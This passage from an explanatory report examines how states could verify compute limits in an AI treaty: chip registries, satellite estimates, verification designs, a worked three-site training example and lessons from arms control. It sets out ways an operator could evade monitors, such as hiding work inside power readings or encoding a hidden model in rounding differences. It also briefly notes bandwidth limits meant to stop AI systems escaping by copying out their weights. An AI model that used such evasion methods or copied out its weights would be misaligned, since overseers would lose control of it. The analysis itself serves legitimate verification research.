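Avellar and Grunewald also propose that the US government ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If 5% of a site's 10,000 chips were missing, 59 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That is slightly more than the roughly 45 chips a site this size would normally replace in a year, judging by the failure rate in one study they cite. The short deadline is meant to show that a chip was already in the country. It would not expose a hidden site in the same country, because the operator could fetch the chip from there.

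Returns and inspections both work best with a chip registry, a central list of serial numbers, owners and locations. Inspectors can tell a chip is missing only if they know it should be there. Current US export records show the total that exporters have shipped to each customer, but not what is at a site today.

### Counting the chips that nobody has located

A registry that covered every chip from the factory onward would also help with completeness. The verifier could subtract the chips it has found from the total:

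missing chips = chips made − chips confirmed at known sites − chips confirmed destroyed

New chips are fairly easy to count because so few companies can make them, but the existing stock is harder to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses 2025 datasets from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming a company, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners.

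The owner of a chip may be known when its location is not. Epoch AI had identified facilities that house only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. It looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so a government could probably locate many more. By comparison, Fleet Intelligence covers about 0.5% of the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, but it is very loose, at 33 times as many chips as the example's three sites hold. Even a 1% error in the world total would be about 200,000 chips, nearly seven times as many as the example uses.

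Smuggling can widen the gap quickly. Rajaraman and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, slightly more than the three-site run needs. In the cases they describe, investigators reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later.

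### Estimating a data centre's size from above

If the verifier can't enter a site, it can estimate the site's computing power from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on and around a building indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. Dividing this by the power each chip needs gives a rough number of chips.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies this approach to a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, and also uses company disclosures and information about which chips were available. In November 2026, it put the site at 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and as much computing power as 81,000 H100 chips. Satellite images can also show whether a building is in use. In the study's image from 18 August, coloured traces on some cooling-tower fans indicate that one building is operating. Satellites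 record different colours at slightly different moments, so only turning fans leave these traces.

Estimating a data centre's computing capacity requires knowing the type of chip as well as the electricity supply. In November, Epoch AI calculated that Horinger had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI also estimates that Horinger has about 18% as much electrical power as Colossus 2. The percentages differ because Huawei's chips do less computation with the same electricity. A verifier who assumed equally efficient chips at both sites would overestimate Horinger's computing capacity by a factor of about 2.6.

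Smaller errors matter too. If the estimate of Horinger's power and the assumed efficiency of its chips could each be wrong by a factor of 1.2, the true figure could be anywhere from 56,000 to 117,000 H100-equivalents. The operator could have 36,000 more than the estimate, enough for the whole three-site run, without adding a building. Satellite estimates are therefore much better for detecting a large site than for checking whether its owner has declared every chip inside.

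### The size at which sites disappear

Satellite detection may fail below about 10 megawatts, which is roughly what 10,000 H100s need. Each of the example's three sites is therefore at the edge of what satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten explain how the visible signs fade as a site gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | What it could be confused with |
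|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square metres | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines and factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Millions of commercial electricity customers |

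The 10-megawatt figure is based on limited evidence from one open-source program that sorts satellite images. In its test, the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Those four were all under 3.5 megawatts, so the test shows little about sites of 4 to 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

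However, nobody in the test was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Aircraft could take sharper pictures, but a state can close its airspace. Electricity records could reveal a large, steady load only if the power company cooperates, and even then, many factories have similar loads.

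Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as compute thresholds fall, finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail. Monitoring known chips becomes more expensive but remains possible, because inspectors can check them one by one. Tracking new chips also remains feasible because production is highly concentrated. But hidden sites become harder to find because each one is less conspicuous and more buildings might contain one.

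At the example's 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a site with 1,000 chips would need about 19 months to reach the hypothetical treaty limit of 2 × 10^25 operations. It would need only 29 days if the limit were 10^24, as in the strictest of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Twenty such sites that pooled their work could reach the higher limit in 29 days, ignoring the losses from splitting the run. Koopmanschap and Barten expect pressure to lower thresholds because better training methods reduce the compute that dangerous capabilities require.

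Their ranking depends partly on the assumption that continuous monitoring of known chips is technically sufficient, because inspectors could cut a facility's power as a last resort. They do not consider whether a state would allow this, and most of the monitoring methods they rely on are still untested against a determined state. Checking known chips could therefore fail before the search for hidden ones does. They also do not recommend concentrating research on hidden sites, because progress may be easier on the other problems.

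If the parties to an agreement tracked all new chips reliably, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, at the start of the agreement. Sales records, building permits and whistleblowers could help, though a small site has fewer employees who might report it. This wider search matters because inspecting individual facilities can miss hidden activity. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on such inspections and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the agency then began to draw on a broad range of information about each state's nuclear capabilities.

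## How the methods are combined into a verification scheme

A verifier can't answer all four questions about the operator's declaration with any one method, so it has to combine several in a scheme. A scheme has a rule, a set of declarations, evidence on each of the four questions, and a procedure for settling conflicts in the evidence. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* discusses a rule much like the hypothetical treaty limit. Under that rule, the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and no such run could go ahead without monitoring.

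Researchers usually develop a method to answer only some of the questions. Cankaya and colleagues designed their network gateway to help show that declared work ran and that known chips did nothing else. They leave hidden data centres to other methods.

### Four designs

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues argue that a complete version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to get past all six. But they expect cheats to find ways around the technical layers until research has progressed much further. For instance, researchers have yet to solve the problem of using the data exchanged between chips to confirm that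 the chips ran only the declared work. The layers that depend on people could start much sooner.

Harack and colleagues describe a scheme whose main parts are single-purpose verification devices inside data centres and a separate data centre, checked by all parties, where computers analyse confidential data. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many sites with almost no loss of efficiency, so the scheme has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. They judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

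MIRI, where Scher and Thiergart work, has drafted an agreement to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit training compute, gather AI chips into monitored sites and check what the chips do there. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could still use existing AI. The drafters believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, though better training methods could weaken it. Few large training runs would be legal, so the verifier would mostly need to confirm that chips are idle or running permitted models, and power meters are well suited to this.

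The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents Plan A as a year-by-year scenario that it recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and pause AI development from 2035 to 2040, at about the level of top human experts. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which examines how long such deals can last, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters. Companies also have to publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations stay private.

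The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by a blogger who wrote some of Plan A's text, adds that chip factories, buyers and data centres would all have to register and accept inspections. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time.

| Design | What the parties declare | Main evidence at each site | What they must build first |
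|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Large collections of chips and their uses | Signed chip records, captured traffic, power readings, staff reports | Secure chips or vetted taps and sensors, and trusted clusters. The personnel layers need little preparation |
| Harack and colleagues | The computing that the rule covers | Records from single-purpose devices | The devices and a jointly checked data centre |
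| MIRI's draft | Chips, which move to monitored sites | Monitoring of what the chips do | Nothing new, in its authors' view |
| Plan A | All compute, with training methods made public | Chip counts, audits and monitoring devices | Monitoring technology, and later the halting software |

Baker et al. and Harack et al. both want re-runs to happen in a facility that the two sides have secured. Ownership of the equipment is more contentious. Baker et al. want both sides to vet the taps and sensors, but each side might still suspect the other of planting a flaw that the vetting missed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* avoids the need for chips that both sides trust by separating the fast chips that repeat the work from small, simple processors that hash data, compare results and control what information gets out. Each side can then concentrate on securing the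 simple processors, which are much easier to inspect than AI chips.

The procedure, the last part of a scheme, can affect the other parts, as it does with the halting software. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also enforce a rule, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Plan A would let either government halt training on its own. This would keep a cheating government from vetoing the halt, but it would also let a government that misread a power meter, or pretended to, stop an honest run at all three sites.

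### What Plan A's authors think it would cost

In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The chips in the three-site run cost about $900 million, and 1% of that is $9 million. Storing the data behind the gateways' hashes would cost about €13 million if the sites exchanged updates at every step, but about €27,000 if they did so every 500 steps. Kokotajlo's estimate therefore looks plausible for training with infrequent exchanges, but too low for training with an exchange at every step.

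The monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), much less than the five years in Harack and colleagues' rating. One to two years might be enough for working prototypes, since many of the parts already exist, but it leaves little time to test them against a state's best attackers. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could restart once better tools were available.

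Astral Codex Ten also reports the authors' estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, partly from the manufacturers' customer records. Based on Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips, the other 1.5% would be about 300,000, though they would not all be on one side. At the rate in the example, that many chips would reach the hypothetical treaty limit of 2 × 10^25 operations in about two days.

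Plan A can tolerate this because it judges completeness by whether a secret project could overtake the open ones. It calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage. A treaty with a fixed limit on each run does not have this margin. It is unclear how well the calculation would hold up if a secret project could also use everything that the open projects had to publish.

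Plan A would also make it difficult to spread a run across several sites. To keep AI systems from escaping, it would limit data centres' bandwidth so much that copying a model's weights out would take decades. At about 10 kilobits a second, copying the example's 800-gigabyte model would take 20 years. The three-site run needs 1.3 gigabits a second, about 130,000 times as much, even with an exchange only every 500 steps. Unless sites could have special links to one another, companies would have to do each run in one place. This would simplify verification, but a country would have to accept that its chips could not contribute to a run abroad.

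Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

A hidden fourth site might escape every meter and gateway, but people have to build and run it. Baker and colleagues therefore want programmes that let staff report violations confidentially and reward them for doing so. The programmes would be limited to treaty violations, so that staff don't disclose trade secrets in general. Such programmes have precedents and need no new technology.

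How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If n people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 64% for 50 people but about 10% for five. Assuming independence favours the verifier, because a state would choose people it trusts and could threaten all their families at once. Baker and colleagues examine the problem of protecting whistleblowers from a state.

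Distance may help in this case. If the three sites are in three countries, a cheating government cannot easily silence the staff at the other two, many of whom would notice if a site's updates stopped making sense. A fourth site under that government's control would not have this advantage.

Interviews do not require anyone to volunteer. Inspectors could separately ask engineers at each site about the same events, such as which days the second site was out of service, and compare their answers with each other and with the power records. Better lie detection might make interviews more revealing, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse such technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, where they could question employees and examine hardware by hand.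 That would make it harder for staff to keep to a prepared story for months.

Intelligence agencies could also look for the hidden fourth site without the operator's cooperation. But an agency that finds it may refuse to reveal how it knows, and other countries would then have to take its word for it.

### When two checks are really one

Adding a second check helps most if it can catch a cheat who has beaten the first. If two independent checks each miss a violation 20% of the time, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But suppose there is a 15% chance that the operator has extracted the chips' private keys, which defeats both checks. Both will then miss the violation about 15% of the time, and a third check that relies on the same keys would hardly help.

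Several of the methods depend on each other in this way:

| What goes wrong | Checks that can fail together |
|---|---|
| The operator extracts the chips' keys | Attestation, workload certificates, signed sensor readings, location by signal delay |
| The declaration describes work that never ran | Power limits on hidden work, and totals calculated from the declared tokens |
| The trusted cluster gives false results | Re-runs of training segments, and checks of the data behind the gateway's hashes |
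| Inspectors overlook a cable or a door | The gateway, the power meter, and inferences about where an update came from |
| The staff involved are all loyal to the cheat | Whistleblower reports and interviews |

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent. That seems fair for the chip features and the external devices, but it is less clear for taps and power meters, which might both send their data to the same trusted cluster. A flaw in that cluster could then defeat them together. Using two clusters with different hardware would reduce this risk, but the matches would be looser.

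A shared dependence matters less if somebody can test it separately. For example, using power readings to put an upper bound on hidden work assumes that the declared work ran, and re-running random segments of the declared work tests that assumption. The two methods are stronger together than either is alone, even though they are not independent. The re-runs should be done first, because without them a power reading is weak evidence against hidden work.

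### The three-site run from declaration to verdict

Researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum scheme, according to *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. The operator declares its workloads, and the verifier checks these declarations using devices added to existing data centres and a small computing cluster that lets very little information out. The example below follows this scheme but adds inspectors. It assumes that the gateway and the cluster work as intended, which nobody has shown for a run of this size.

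The operator asks for approval of the three-site run and its 3.6 × 10^25 operations. It declares the serial numbers of all 30,000 chips, the code, the counting rules, and the hashes of the starting weights and the training text. The sites will exchange updates every 500 steps.

Before training starts, inspectors visit all three sites on the same day. At each one, they pick 59 chips at random and have each sign a fresh message while they watch. That sample gives them a 95% chance of noticing if 5% of the chips were missing. They also install the power meter and the gateway, and search the building for other cables and for transmitters.

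Training takes 35 days and has 600 rounds of 500 steps each. The operator keeps one record per round for each of the three sites, or 1,800 records in total. At the end of every round, the operator commits to its records, and the gateways hash the updates at both ends of each link. Each day, the verifier sends random numbers for shuffling the text.

The verifier re-runs each record with an independent probability of about 3.3%, or 59 records on average. If 5% of the records are false, this gives the same 95% chance of detection. Each record contains 2 × 10^22 operations, which a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would take about 14 hours to repeat. Repeating all 59 would take the cluster 34 days, so it could just about keep pace with the training.

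Suppose that 58 re-runs match and one from the second site does not. The mismatch could be a forgery or an innocent fault, and the power meter shows that the site's consumption fell for three hours that day. The parties should have agreed in advance on what happens next, because afterwards each would prefer whatever procedure suited its case. One reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. The cluster repeats the re-run on different chips, in case one of its own was faulty.
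2. The operator explains the mismatch within a fixed time. The verifier gives weight only to records that the operator committed to before it knew which ones the verifier would pick.
3. The cluster re-runs the rounds just before and after, and an extra random sample from the same site.
4. If doubts remain, inspectors visit the site, examine the chips and interview the staff.

In this case, the operator says some chips failed and the software restarted with fewer, which changed the order of the additions. A log the operator committed to that evening shows the restart. The cluster repeats the round with the smaller number of chips, and the result matches. If the log had not shown a restart, there would have been little reason to accept the explanation.

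The verifier can now check the total. The re-runs confirm that each record takes 2 × 10^22 operations, so 1,800 records take 3.6 × 10^25. The verifier also looks for near-duplicates. The speed of the re-runs is another check. The operator declared 40% utilisation, so if the cluster's chips reach 50% with the same code, the sites could have finished in 28 days and had a week left for another 0.9 × 10^25 operations between them. But 1,000 chips often work more efficiently than 10,000, so the verifier could not treat the whole difference as hidden work.

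Confirming the weights is simpler. The verifier checks that the records form a single chain leading to the delivered model, then uses its own equipment to hash the copy at each site.

The scheme is weakest against hidden work on the known chips. If the results for the A100 chip also held for these chips, each site could hide about 1.2 × 10^25 operations within its power reading. The gateway prevents the sites from openly combining this work, so they could train three hidden models, each below the treaty limit.

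The protection fails if the re-runs tolerate rounding differences, because the operator could then hide a second model in the training updates. If each copy of that model takes 16 updates to send, the sites could exchange it about 37 times in 600 rounds, or roughly once a day. It is doubtful that this would be enough to train a good model, but the verifier could not rule out a joint hidden run of up to 3.6 × 10^25 operations, as large as the declared one. Requiring the re-runs to match every bit would prevent the operator from hiding a model this way.

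| Question | Main evidence | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Did the declared work run? | 59 re-runs, daily random numbers, gateway records | A small number of false records |
| Does it add up to the declared compute? | Operations per record, a search for duplicates, the speed of the re-runs | Operations that the code lists but the chips skipped |
| Are these the resulting weights? | The chain of records and a hash computed at each site | Changes to a copy after the check |
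| Was anything left out at the known sites? | Power readings, gateway records, chip counts | Up to 1.2 × 10^25 hidden operations at each site |
| Was a whole site left out? | Chip registry, satellite images, intelligence, whistleblowers | Smaller sites, and larger ones that a state hides well |

The verifier would probably conclude that the declared run took place and produced the declared weights, but it could not certify that the operator did nothing else. Under the buffer Baker and colleagues suggest, the verifier would investigate any unexplained 10^25 operations at the known sites, but the power readings are too imprecise to detect a discrepancy of that size. Monitoring also has to continue after the run, because one site alone could reach the treaty limit in 58 days.

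Deciding how much of this doubt to accept is a political choice. War on the Rocks gives the example of the talks on a full nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each government chose its number according to how much of that uncertainty it would accept. The talks failed, and the treaty that the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

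Speed matters as well as certainty. If the verifier in the example began its re-runs only after training ended, it would finish 34 days later, and a dishonest operator could use the model in the meantime. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that cheaper monitoring and a faster response can both make cooperation last longer. Its condition for a deal between equals is that a country that broke it would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage, which gives the other side time to detect the violation and react.

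### What governments and companies have promised

The commitments that governments and companies made in 2026 are much weaker than any of the four designs. In September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" on whether their systems behave as intended, and to try to keep their AI from hacking into other systems. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. None of the reported terms involves measuring compute, counting chips or checking where a model's weights came from.

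Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI has said it will do the same, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. These evaluators could ask engineers about a training run and perhaps notice if the records were inconsistent. This resembles the interviews in Baker and colleagues' scheme, but the evaluators would see the run through the company's own computers, so they would have no independent measurement of it. In the same article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes several possible agreements between governments and considers a speed limit on self-improving AI the hardest to reach. That agreement would also most clearly need verified compute figures.

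Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks could in principle include compute, but Britain has so far proposed only principles, with no method of measurement.

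Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in May 2026 to begin a government dialogue on AI, and that the United States later proposed that each side notify the other of serious AI incidents. They did not sign an AI treaty. Notification would rely on each government to report its own incidents honestly.

Domestic law could provide some of the personnel layer sooner. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that whistleblower protections for AI staff could win a veto-proof majority in the US Congress, though he is less sure of this than of support for tighter chip export controls. Companies that build verification devices also need direction. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, says that some tools can support many rules while others serve only one, and asks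 governments and companies which claims they most want to verify.

The nearest thing to a new official measurement is an annual survey of data centres of 1 megawatt or more, which the US Energy Information Administration proposed on 27 November 2026. It would replace estimates of their electricity use with figures for each facility. The agency expects about 1,400 data centres to respond, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Each of the example's sites uses about 10 megawatts, so any in the United States would be well above the threshold. However, the survey would depend on what operators report, and an annual total would be little help in checking a single training run. Thirty-five days at full power come to about a tenth of a site's yearly electricity use, and that electricity could have powered almost any computation.

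## Disputes over secrecy, false alarms and whom to trust

Weak oversight is common in arms control too. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of agreements have no oversight at all, and called this a political choice. Governments that want stricter checks on AI would have to settle several disputes that better instruments alone cannot end.

### Evidence that reassures a rival can also inform it

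Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons when both would save money. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain it, they argue, because a state could prove its honesty by letting its rival look wherever it liked. Their own explanation has three premises:

1. A state will keep to a limit only if its rival would probably notice cheating.
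2. The access that exposes cheating also exposes other things, such as military weaknesses.
3. If the rival learns too much, it may gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal.

A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the state under inspection. If the lowest level that deters is above the highest level that is safe, no deal is possible. Leaving out the discount that states apply to later gains, their condition for deterrence is:

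[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret cheating succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the cheat loses if the deal ends, G is what success is worth, and k is the cost of trying. With S = 10, G = 50, k = 1 and λ = 10%, monitoring has to expose at least 33% of attempts. If λ is 20%, it has to expose almost 88%. Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships without inspections because battleships took years to build. The three-site training run takes 35 days, which suggests that an AI agreement would need much closer monitoring.

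Iraq shows what can happen when no level of monitoring suits both sides. In the 1990s, inspectors looking for banned weapons wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that hid his weapons programmes. The same office ran his personal security, at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspections even after it had suspended the programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. A government that refuses a network gateway at one of its data centres might likewise be protecting something the treaty allows.

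Mark Daley of Canada's Western University applies the argument to AI in War on the Rocks. The same cluster of chips may do commercial, military and intelligence work. A verifier who checks a training run there could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Even a series of reports with little detail could reveal how often the laboratory runs experiments. A rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

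Daley expects these worries to reinforce each other. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which raises more doubt about whether it is complying. Its rival then asks for more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

The agreement Daley considers would monitor large training runs without limiting what a country's AI can do. The Soviet Union might have objected to that on principle. According to a history of verification from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the United States thought promises to disarm were empty without controls, while the Soviet Union regarded verification without disarmament as close to espionage.

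The main reply is that a check can show whether a party is complying without revealing its secrets. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible partly because American negotiators stopped asking for inspections anywhere at any time. They instead proposed a sensor at one missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type and reveal nothing technical about the others. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how inspectors used neutron emissions to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage.

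Hashes, trusted clusters and yes-or-no answers could do the same for AI. In the three-site example, the cluster re-runs 59 records and reports only whether each one passed. Those answers contain at most 59 bits of information, while the model's weights take up 6.4 trillion bits, so the verifier could learn almost nothing about the weights as long as the cluster is secure.

This protects the contents of the work much better than its schedule. The verifier would still know that the operator has 30,000 chips, and could tell from gaps between the hashes when a site stopped working. A power meter would show the same pauses. The two sides could send the meter readings to the trusted cluster and have it release only a pass or fail, but they would then depend even more on the cluster. Daley also points out that no protocol can control what intelligence agencies work out from other sources, such as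 satellite images and job advertisements.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, consider some of these secrets less valuable than they seem. They argue that leading American and Chinese companies already understand most of the industry's general technical measurements, except for recent breakthroughs. They were discussing what companies should publish, not what inspectors should see.

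How severe the problem is also depends on what else happens at a site. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a state should find inspections much easier to accept at a commercial data centre than at a military one. A state could move its secret work out of the declared sites, but the verifier would then have to check that nobody was training a large model at the secret sites, where access would be hardest to get.

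### What one alarm in 8.8 hours would mean for 100,000 chips

Kimpson's monitor, which compares a chip's electric current with recordings of permitted work, raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitoring 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, and monitoring the 30,000 chips in the example would produce about 3,400. An inspectorate would have to ignore most of them, and a cheat could hope that it would ignore the real alarm too.

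The figure of 11,000 is only an illustration, because one alarm is too few to estimate the true rate reliably. That alarm came during 8.35 hours of idle time, so the true rate for idle chips could be as high as 0.6 an hour per chip, or 60,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. The monitor raised no alarms during 28 minutes of permitted inference, which is consistent with anything from zero to about 630,000 an hour across the same number of chips. Conditions also change from day to day. The monitor classed 0.1% of five-second idle windows as suspicious on one day and 9% on the next.

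Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Researchers have since published several false-alarm rates, but these come from single machines or simulated data centres.

Large training runs use many chips at once, so the verifier can learn more from the number of chips in alarm at the same time than from any single alarm. In Kimpson's test, false alarms probably took up no more than 0.1% of idle time. At that rate, if chips raise false alarms independently, a site with 10,000 idle chips would have about ten in false alarm at any moment. A hidden run on 1,000 chips would keep roughly 1,000 in alarm.

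If the verifier investigated a site only when at least 50 chips were triggering alarms, false alarms alone would almost never lead to an investigation. A cheat could avoid investigation by training on fewer chips, but at the example's rate, even 50 chips would need more than 30 years to reach the hypothetical treaty limit of 2 × 10^25 operations.

A cheat with many sites would have a better chance of going undetected. Thirty hidden chips at each of 100 sites would stay below the alarm level at every site, and together they could in theory reach the treaty limit in about six months. The verifier should therefore also add up the chips that trigger alarms across all sites. It would normally expect a total of about 1,000, and the hidden run would raise this to about 4,000.

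All of this assumes that false alarms are independent. If a software update made permitted work look unusual, it could trigger false alarms on thousands of chips at once, and counting those alarms would make the problem look worse.

The verifier can also combine evidence over time. Kimpson and colleagues did this in their simulations of a meter on a whole data centre. Their basic test wrongly flags 1% of five-minute samples, which is about three a day at each facility. Instead of reacting to each one, they calculate p, the share of innocent samples that look at least as much like training as the new sample does, and turn it into a factor:

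factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A typical innocent sample has a p of 0.5 and a factor of 0.71. A sample that looks more like training than 99% of innocent ones has a factor of 5. The verifier multiplies the factors as the samples come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. For an innocent facility the factors average 1, so the product does not tend to grow. If the samples are independent, the chance that it ever passes 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. A verifier with 1,000 innocent facilities would expect about one false alarm in total, compared with almost 2,900 flagged samples a day.

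This method takes longer and misses the faintest signals. Against the best disguise the researchers tried, it caught 44% of hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

Raising the alarm level for single chips has a similar drawback. Kimpson's monitor scored each window by how unusual it looked, with an alarm level of 0.629. Permitted work scored as high as 0.68, but the hidden run that most resembled it scored as low as 0.658. A verifier who wanted no false alarms would have had to set the level high enough to miss part of that run.

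Even a very low error rate leaves doubt about whether an alarm is real when cheating is rare. If one of 1,000 facilities were cheating with the best disguise, the verifier could expect about one false alarm and would have an 87% chance of detecting the cheating facility. An alarm would then be slightly more likely to be false than real.

### Three inspections or seven

The parties also have to agree on how many inspections the verifier may make. American, British and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a number in the nuclear test-ban talks that ended in 1963, where the alarms to be inspected were unidentified tremors.

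According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the United States at first wanted 20 inspections a year, enough to cover 20% of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If ten of them had been secret tests, 20 random inspections would have had a 90% chance of including at least one, compared with 53% for seven inspections and 27% for three. With only one secret test, the chances would have been 20%, 7% and 3%. Inspectors would presumably have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but none of the three numbers of inspections would have guaranteed finding a test.

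The United States kept reducing the number of inspections it sought. The administration came to regard eight to ten as enough to deter cheating, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the other terms were right. In April 1963, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the West had come down from about 20 to seven. In their letter, included in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), they attributed the remaining gap to "two different lines of reasoning". The Americans based their number on how many inspections would deter cheating. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev often said that more than three would amount to spying.

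Khrushchev opposed inspections for much the same reason that Coe and Vaynman describe. Burr and Montford quote his memoirs, which say inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Britain had also resisted inspections between the wars, because its military stocks were dangerously low. An operator with fewer working chips than its rivals believe might likewise refuse inspections even if it had broken no rule.

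The negotiators looked for a compromise. A newspaper report from that April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, describes a Western offer believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. This would have let inspectors visit more often in a suspicious year and less often in a quiet one. But on 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. The three governments then banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where they needed no inspections.

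American officials disagreed about how much doubt to accept in monitoring a nuclear test ban. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the country would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one. Conservative senators had demanded a system that no cheat could evade. *The politics of verification* (1993), a study of talks on limiting nuclear tests, accuses opponents of a ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties in monitoring and then calling them a fatal flaw.

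Daley expects the same with AI. Some critics will find real defects, and others will treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification cannot work. He suggests that the parties agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, let independent groups repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty. For the three-site run, they could require a 90% chance of detecting an undeclared run of 2 × 10^25 operations within 30 days. Researchers could then test whether a system meets that standard, but not whether 90% is enough.

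Joint testing can begin before governments agree on a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the full nuclear test ban. AI is developing too fast for such a long process, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that the parties can revise as they learn. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by a change of leadership or unrest can make arms control agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*.

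### Who makes and guards the instruments

A power reading or a signed report is only as trustworthy as the people who design, make, install and guard the device behind it.

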